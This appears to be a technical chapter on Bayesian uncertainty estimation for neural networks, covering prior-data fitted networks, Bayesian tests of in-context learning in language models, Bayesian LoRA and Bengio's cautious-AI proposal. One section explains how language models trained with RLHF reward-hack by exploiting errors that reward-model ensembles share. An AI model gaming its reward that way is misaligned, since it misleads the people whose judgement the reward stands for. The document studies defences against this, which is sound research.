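Critics of Bayesian methods conclude that a posterior over network weights will share the mistakes of ordinary training, because both favour the same functions. Defenders reply that the posterior still gives the lung rule a probability of 0.1%, while a single network discards it. A cautious system could respond to any function above some small probability instead of relying on the average. Critics answer that a large network has so many plausible functions that, for almost any action, one of them will predict harm. Defenders accept this for complete functions but point out that functions can differ in many details and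 still agree on the feature that matters for a decision.

The two sides also disagree about whether a better prior would solve the problem. Critics say anyone who can write down a prior that favours lung rules could train an ordinary ensemble to favour them too. Defenders think an explicitly Bayesian method might represent improbable functions more efficiently. If ensemble members were posterior samples, about one in a thousand would be a lung rule, so only about one in 200 ensembles of five would contain one. But a practical approximate posterior also uses a limited number of samples or stays near one solution, so this advantage remains hypothetical for large networks.

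More varied data would quickly show which rule is right. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong at random. Each correctly labelled X-ray on which the two rules disagree then shifts the odds toward the lung rule by a factor of 19, so three of them would turn odds of 999:1 for the marker rule into about 7:1 for the lung rule. But someone would have to think of collecting those X-rays, because the epistemic uncertainty estimate is close to zero on them and so would not help to find them.

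## Transformers, language models and reward models

The result in the pneumonia example depended on a prior that favoured the marker rule. In practice, a network's prior comes from its architecture and starting weights, and nobody chooses it specifically for X-rays. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, let researchers choose a prior by simulation. A transformer reads a sequence of items, called tokens, and combines information from all of them through an operation called attention, so its input can be an entire training set.

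### Learning Bayesian prediction from simulated datasets

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced prior-data fitted networks (PFNs). Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a function from the prior.
2. Use it to generate a dataset D and one further example (x, y).
3. Give the network D and x but not y, and let it output a distribution q(y | x, D).
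4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss −log q(y | x, D).

After training, the weights stay fixed. The user enters a real dataset and a new input, and the network returns a prediction in a single pass.

The best possible network of this kind outputs the posterior predictive p(y | x, D) under the prior used for the simulations. Among simulated cases with the same D and x, the hidden outcome y follows this distribution. As shown earlier for classifiers, the expected log loss is lowest when q matches the distribution of the outcomes.

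Suppose the simulator draws each coin's probability of heads uniformly between 0 and 1. Among the simulated coins that gave three heads in four tosses, the fifth toss is heads two thirds of the time, so the network minimizes its loss by outputting 2/3. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If the simulator used only coins with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the best output for the same four tosses would be 0.76.

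The posterior here is over functions that could have produced D. The network has a single setting of its weights, not a distribution over them.

For Gaussian processes with a known kernel, Müller and colleagues found that the network's means and error bars were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the kernel's parameters were unknown, the network was more than 200 times as fast as fitting them to each dataset and at least 1,000 times as fast as a standard form of HMC.

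TabPFN applies the method to tables of data. The network has about 7 million weights, according to the overview *TabPFN* (2025). *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that TabPFN's uncertainty depends closely on the prior its designers chose. If real tables differ from the simulated ones it was trained on, the error bars can be wrong even if the network has learned its task perfectly.

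### How closely small transformers match exact answers

Researchers can measure how well a transformer has learned Bayesian prediction by using tasks where the exact answer has a formula. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) calls such tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels". In one of them, a random rule pairs each of 20 symbols with a different symbol, and the transformer sees the pairs one at a time. After 12 pairs, the eight remaining symbols are equally likely, so the entropy of the next prediction should be 3 bits. In another task, the transformer receives a description of a random process with five hidden states and tracks the state from noisy observations.

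*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) used sequences in which each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of values that evolve independently. The table linking symbols to pairs changes with every sequence, so the transformer must infer it each time. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tested whether a transformer can also infer the type of rule. Half of the rules for 16 numbers were rotations, which add the same amount to every number and start again at 0 after 15. The other half were arbitrary pairings. After one example, both types are still equally likely. A second example that fits the same rotation has probability 1 under that rotation and 1/15 under an arbitrary pairing, so the odds become 15:1 in favor of a rotation.

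The table gives the average gap between the transformer and the exact Bayesian answer. The gap is the extra log loss for Feder and Urbanke, and the difference in entropy for the others.

| Task | Gap under good conditions (bits) | Gap under harder conditions (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing 20 symbols (Agarwal and colleagues) | 0.003 | Not reported |
| Tracking a hidden state (Agarwal and colleagues) | 0.00008, 20 steps as in training | 0.029, 50 steps |
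| Hidden pairs of values (Feder and Urbanke) | 0.002, eight layers | 0.1, two layers and less training |
| Rotation or arbitrary pairing (Dalal and colleagues) | 0.12, ordinary numbers | 1.28, symbols relabelled in every sequence |

The smallest gaps depend on details of the network and the task. To compare architectures, Agarwal and colleagues also trained a transformer of almost the same size. Its gap on the hidden-state task was 0.049 bits, about 650 times as large. In Feder and Urbanke's task, the two-layer networks did no better than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Dalal and colleagues found that even a transformer with 316 million weights failed on tasks that need arithmetic when they relabelled the symbols differently in each sequence. A single fixed relabelling caused no difficulty, so the network could learn the arithmetic only if each symbol kept the same meaning across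 sequences.

*Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) explains why depth matters for Gaussian process regression. Computing the posterior mean and variance requires solving a system of linear equations, and Kang and colleagues construct a transformer in which each layer performs one step of an iterative solution. With a single observation, a kernel value of 1, a noise variance of 0.25 and a step size of 0.5, each layer multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.375, so four layers reduce the error to about 2% of its initial value. The system becomes harder to solve with more observations, and the depth this construction needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset.

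The construction does not prove that training finds this solution, but in experiments trained networks behaved as it predicts. They became more accurate with depth, and at a fixed depth their error grew with the size of the dataset. On house prices in Sacramento, the transformer's predictions closely followed those of a Gaussian process except in areas with no nearby observations. This inaccuracy is a problem because epistemic uncertainty is greatest in those areas.

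A transformer that matches the Bayesian answer also makes the same mistakes. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences of 64 symbols with a fixed table of pairs, then shuffled the symbols in the test sequences. The two values read from the training table no longer evolved independently, but both the transformer and the exact Bayesian predictor still predicted as if they did. Feder and Urbanke calculated from the training prior alone that the regret in one setting would level off at 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens it was 2.299 bits for the exact Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for the transformer. The transformer was within 0.01 bits of the Bayesian answer but more than 2 bits from the target, and a longer sequence would not have closed that gap.

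### The martingale test for language models

Language models can also predict from examples in a prompt, such as a list of coin tosses or patient records, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and many have proposed that it is approximately Bayesian. But nobody can write down the prior of a model trained on text from the internet, so there is no exact Bayesian answer to compare the model's predictions with.

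Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, therefore tested a property that holds for every Bayesian predictor when the order of the data is irrelevant. If the model samples further data from its own predictions and adds them to the prompt, its predictions must stay the same on average:

p(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ)

A sequence of predictions with this property is called a martingale. In the earlier coin example with a uniform prior, three heads in four tosses give a prediction of 2/3. Now draw a toss from this prediction and add it to the data. With probability 2/3 it is heads and the next prediction is 5/7, and with probability 1/3 it is tails and the next prediction is 4/7. The average is

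(2/3)(5/7) + (1/3)(4/7) = 2/3

A coin toss generated by the model adds no information about the coin. If the model's average prediction drifts as such tosses are added to its input, its predictions are changing as if its own output were evidence.

Sampling in this way can also reveal epistemic uncertainty, which a prediction of a single outcome cannot do, as the example of the two coin forecasters showed. If the uniform-prior forecaster generates thousands of further tosses, the share of heads settles at a value that differs from run to run. The distribution of these values over many runs is exactly the posterior for the coin's probability of heads, with a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.18. A forecaster certain that this probability is 2/3 would start from the same prediction, but all of its runs would settle at 2/3. Statisticians call the resulting distribution a martingale posterior.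 *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (Nagler and Rügamer, 2025) uses this idea to obtain posteriors from PFNs, and *TabMGP* (2025) applies it to TabPFN, which does not provide this kind of uncertainty by itself.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They compared each model with a Bayesian reference on simulated data:

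- **Coin tosses.** After 50 observed tosses, most models passed when they added 25 of their own, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they added 100, more of them drifted.
- **Gaussian numbers.** In the main comparison every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the reference in other settings.
- **Patient records in words.** GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated.

Falck and colleagues also measured how the spread of the sampled runs changed with n, the number of real tosses the models had seen. The spread should shrink in proportion to 1/√n. It shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the reference. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, may have moved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 away from Bayesian behaviour.

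A model that fails the test is not exactly Bayesian, but the cause may be a small defect that accumulates. If a model has a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each toss, 63% of runs of 100 tosses will contain a lapse. Falck and colleagues mostly used short runs for this reason. Passing the test is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that predicts heads with probability one half whatever the earlier tosses were would pass perfectly.

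Later work has looked for the source of the failures and ways around them. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) points to token position, which affects a language model's output even when the order of the examples should not matter. It reorders the examples and filters out samples that do not behave in a Bayesian way. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the test directly to the model's predicted probabilities, which separates drift in the predictions from sampling noise. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) takes the middle position that language models are Bayesian in expectation but not in realization.

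Falck and colleagues tested only models from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared five families of models before instruction tuning and found that larger and more capable ones update their probabilities more coherently. In 2026, Dalal and colleagues gave their rule-finding tasks to leading language models, which behaved in a broadly Bayesian way but had about 55 times the calibration error of a small transformer trained for those tasks. Dalal and colleagues regard this figure as a rough indication because they could see only some of the language models' probabilities.

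*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) starts with the more basic requirement that a model's probabilities be consistent with each other. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5, someone could sell it a bet on each for a total of 1.10 and pay out only 1 whatever happens. The paper asks the model for such pairs of probabilities both in separate conversations and within one. An inconsistent model has no single posterior to compare with the exact one. Even a perfectly consistent model can be far from the target, since a bad prior also gives consistent probabilities.

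### Posteriors over adapter weights

Another approach puts a posterior over some of a language model's weights. Developers often adapt a pretrained model to a new task with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small additional matrices. As *BaLoRA* (2026) describes it, a layer with pretrained weights W₀ then computes

y = W₀x + BAx

where A has only r rows and B only r columns. A matrix W₀ with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, but with r = 8 the adapter has only 65,536. Bayesian versions average over a posterior for the adapter weights Δ = (A, B), given the fine-tuning data D. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) gives the posterior predictive as

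p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W₀, Δ) p(Δ | D) dΔ

Existing methods differ mainly in how they approximate p(Δ | D). According to *BaRA* (2026), Laplace-LoRA applies a Laplace approximation with Kronecker factors to the adapter. BLoB learns the means and covariances of the adapter weights during fine-tuning, and ScalaBL uses variational inference in an even smaller subspace.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) applied the approach to fairly large models, testing it on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and, for mathematical reasoning, on Qwen models with 14 and 30 billion weights. The larger Qwen model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The paper reports lower log loss and good calibration on shifted data, with accuracy close to that of ordinary LoRA. Showing that the posterior itself is responsible would also require a comparison with an ordinary adapter that has a well-chosen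 temperature.

The posterior predictive averages over adapters that all share the same W₀. If B is fixed and only A is random, the uncertainty can also change each layer's output in only r directions. Suppose a model learned in pretraining that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy, and the fine-tuning data never mention the drug. Every plausible adapter may then still give "safe" a probability of 0.95. If the drug is in fact dangerous, the regret is 4.3 bits, even though the adapters' predictions do not differ. Adapter uncertainty measures only what the fine-tuning data leave open, assuming W₀ is correct, so it gives no information about errors learned in pretraining.

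### Penalising uncertain rewards

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model, a network that scores answers, on human judgements of which answers are better. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward model's target function is human judgement, and the language model can get higher scores by producing answers that the reward model rates more highly than people would. Researchers call this reward hacking.

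One remedy is to lower the reward where the reward model is uncertain. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common penalties are special cases or approximations of one formula:

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

The expectation is over the scores r that the reward models give an answer, and β is the strength of the RLHF penalty for moving away from the original language model. When β is very large, r̃ is the average score, and as β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the lowest score. Between these extremes, r̃ is roughly the average score minus 1/(2β) times the variance. A weaker penalty, which lets the language model move further from the original, therefore makes the reward more pessimistic.

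For two answers scored by three reward models, the formula gives:

| Scores | Average | r̃ with β = 10 | r̃ with β = 1 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 6 | 3 | 2.78 | 1.78 | 1 |
| 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The answer with scores of 1, 2 and 6 wins when the scores are averaged and when β = 10, but loses when β = 1. But none of these rules reduces the error if all three reward models overrate an answer by the same amount.

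How often errors coincide is therefore crucial. Suppose five reward models each have an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.9. The expected variance among their scores for an answer is only 0.1, while the error of their average has a variance of 0.92. Optimisation makes the shared error worse. If a language model picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good answers, and all the reward models share a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1, every model will score the chosen answer about 3.2 too high, and their scores will agree as closely as for any other answer.

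Experiments suggest that shared errors are common. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes work by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving (2022), who trained reward models on different random samples of the same data. The models' disagreement was only weakly related to their error, and using it to choose new examples for labelling worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the models all coming from the same pretrained language model.

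In *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and co-authors compared ensembles whose members were pretrained from different random seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The first kind held up better when a language model was optimised against them, but all their members still shared some failures, which the language model could exploit.

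Most ensembles in use are probably of the less varied kind, because pretraining several language models takes far more computation. *RewardUQ* (2026) lists many methods whose ensemble members are small output layers or LoRA adapters trained on one shared pretrained model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear output layers. This result is consistent with variety mattering, since linear output layers all use the same features.

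*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies language models trained first on a fixed set of data, with a penalty for departing from the original model, and then on new answers that they generate themselves. It reports that a stronger penalty in the first stage leads to more reward hacking on unfamiliar inputs in the second, although researchers usually assume that it makes the second stage safer. The paper measures uncertainty with three reward models of 1.7 billion weights each, all based on the same pretrained model, so its uncertainty signal probably has the weakness that Gleave and Irving found.

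### Bengio's proposal for cautious action

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Yoshua Bengio proposes a more ambitious use of a posterior. An AI system would consider all plausible explanations of its data and reject an action if any of them predicts serious harm. If the correct explanation is among them, the system will reject any action that it predicts will cause serious harm.

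The hypotheses H in this proposal are explanations of the world, such as scientific theories or computer programs, instead of settings of a network's weights. The prior favours short ones. For example, a hypothesis that takes L bits to write down could have a prior probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. Given data D and a context c, the system rejects an action a if it finds a hypothesis with

P(H, harm | a, c, D) > threshold

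Suppose the only hypothesis that predicts harm has a posterior probability of 1%. The average prediction then gives a 99% chance of safety, and a system that follows it might go ahead. Bengio's system would refuse if its threshold were 0.1%.

Nobody could list all the hypotheses, so Bengio would train a neural network to estimate the necessary probabilities, much as a PFN learns to output a posterior predictive. The network could also sample hypotheses conditional on the action causing harm. In the example, the dangerous hypothesis would make up only one in a hundred ordinary posterior samples but all of the conditional ones.

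The guarantee depends on how close the network's posterior is to the true one. Bengio worries less about the network giving substantial probability to incorrect hypotheses, since this only makes the system too cautious. The serious danger is that the network misses a plausible hypothesis. Samples from the network will not reveal the omission, because they will almost never include that hypothesis.

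The average error can be small despite such an omission. If the network gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of 0.01% instead of 1%, the probability is well below the threshold, so the system would accept the action. Yet if the rest of the network's posterior is right, its KL divergence from the true posterior is only 0.036 nats, about the gap that Agarwal and colleagues measured between a small transformer and the exact answer in linear regression with three inputs.

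As remedies, Bengio suggests including hypotheses from a more exploratory source than the network itself in training, and continuing to search for explanations while the system is in use. The system could also draw on the scientific literature, so that its hypotheses include at least every theory people have already proposed. Those theories would get a favourable prior, because citing a published paper takes far fewer bits than stating a new theory. Any theory the system left out would then be one that humans had also missed.

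Critics doubt that this needs a new kind of system. Developers can already lower the threshold at which an ordinary classifier raises an alarm, or use the most pessimistic member of an ensemble. If the members resemble posterior samples, an ensemble of 100 has a 95% chance of including a hypothesis with a probability of 3%. It would need about 3,000 members to have the same chance of including one with a probability of 0.1%. Critics doubt that it is useful to consider such improbable hypotheses because, as they objected earlier, some hypothesis will then predict harm for almost any action. Some also expect that a posterior over a small output layer would provide most of the benefit. The reward-model experiments are evidence against this last suggestion, since members that share a pretrained model also share many of its errors.

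Even an exact posterior depends on the choice of prior. Bengio assumes that the correct explanation has a reasonable length, but whether it passes the threshold depends on its probability relative to all the other explanations. If a wrong explanation fits the data equally well, as the marker rule did, and is 20 bits shorter, the prior makes it about a million times as probable as the correct one. The correct explanation would then fall far below a threshold of 0.1%, and the system could accept a harmful action even if it computed the posterior exactly.
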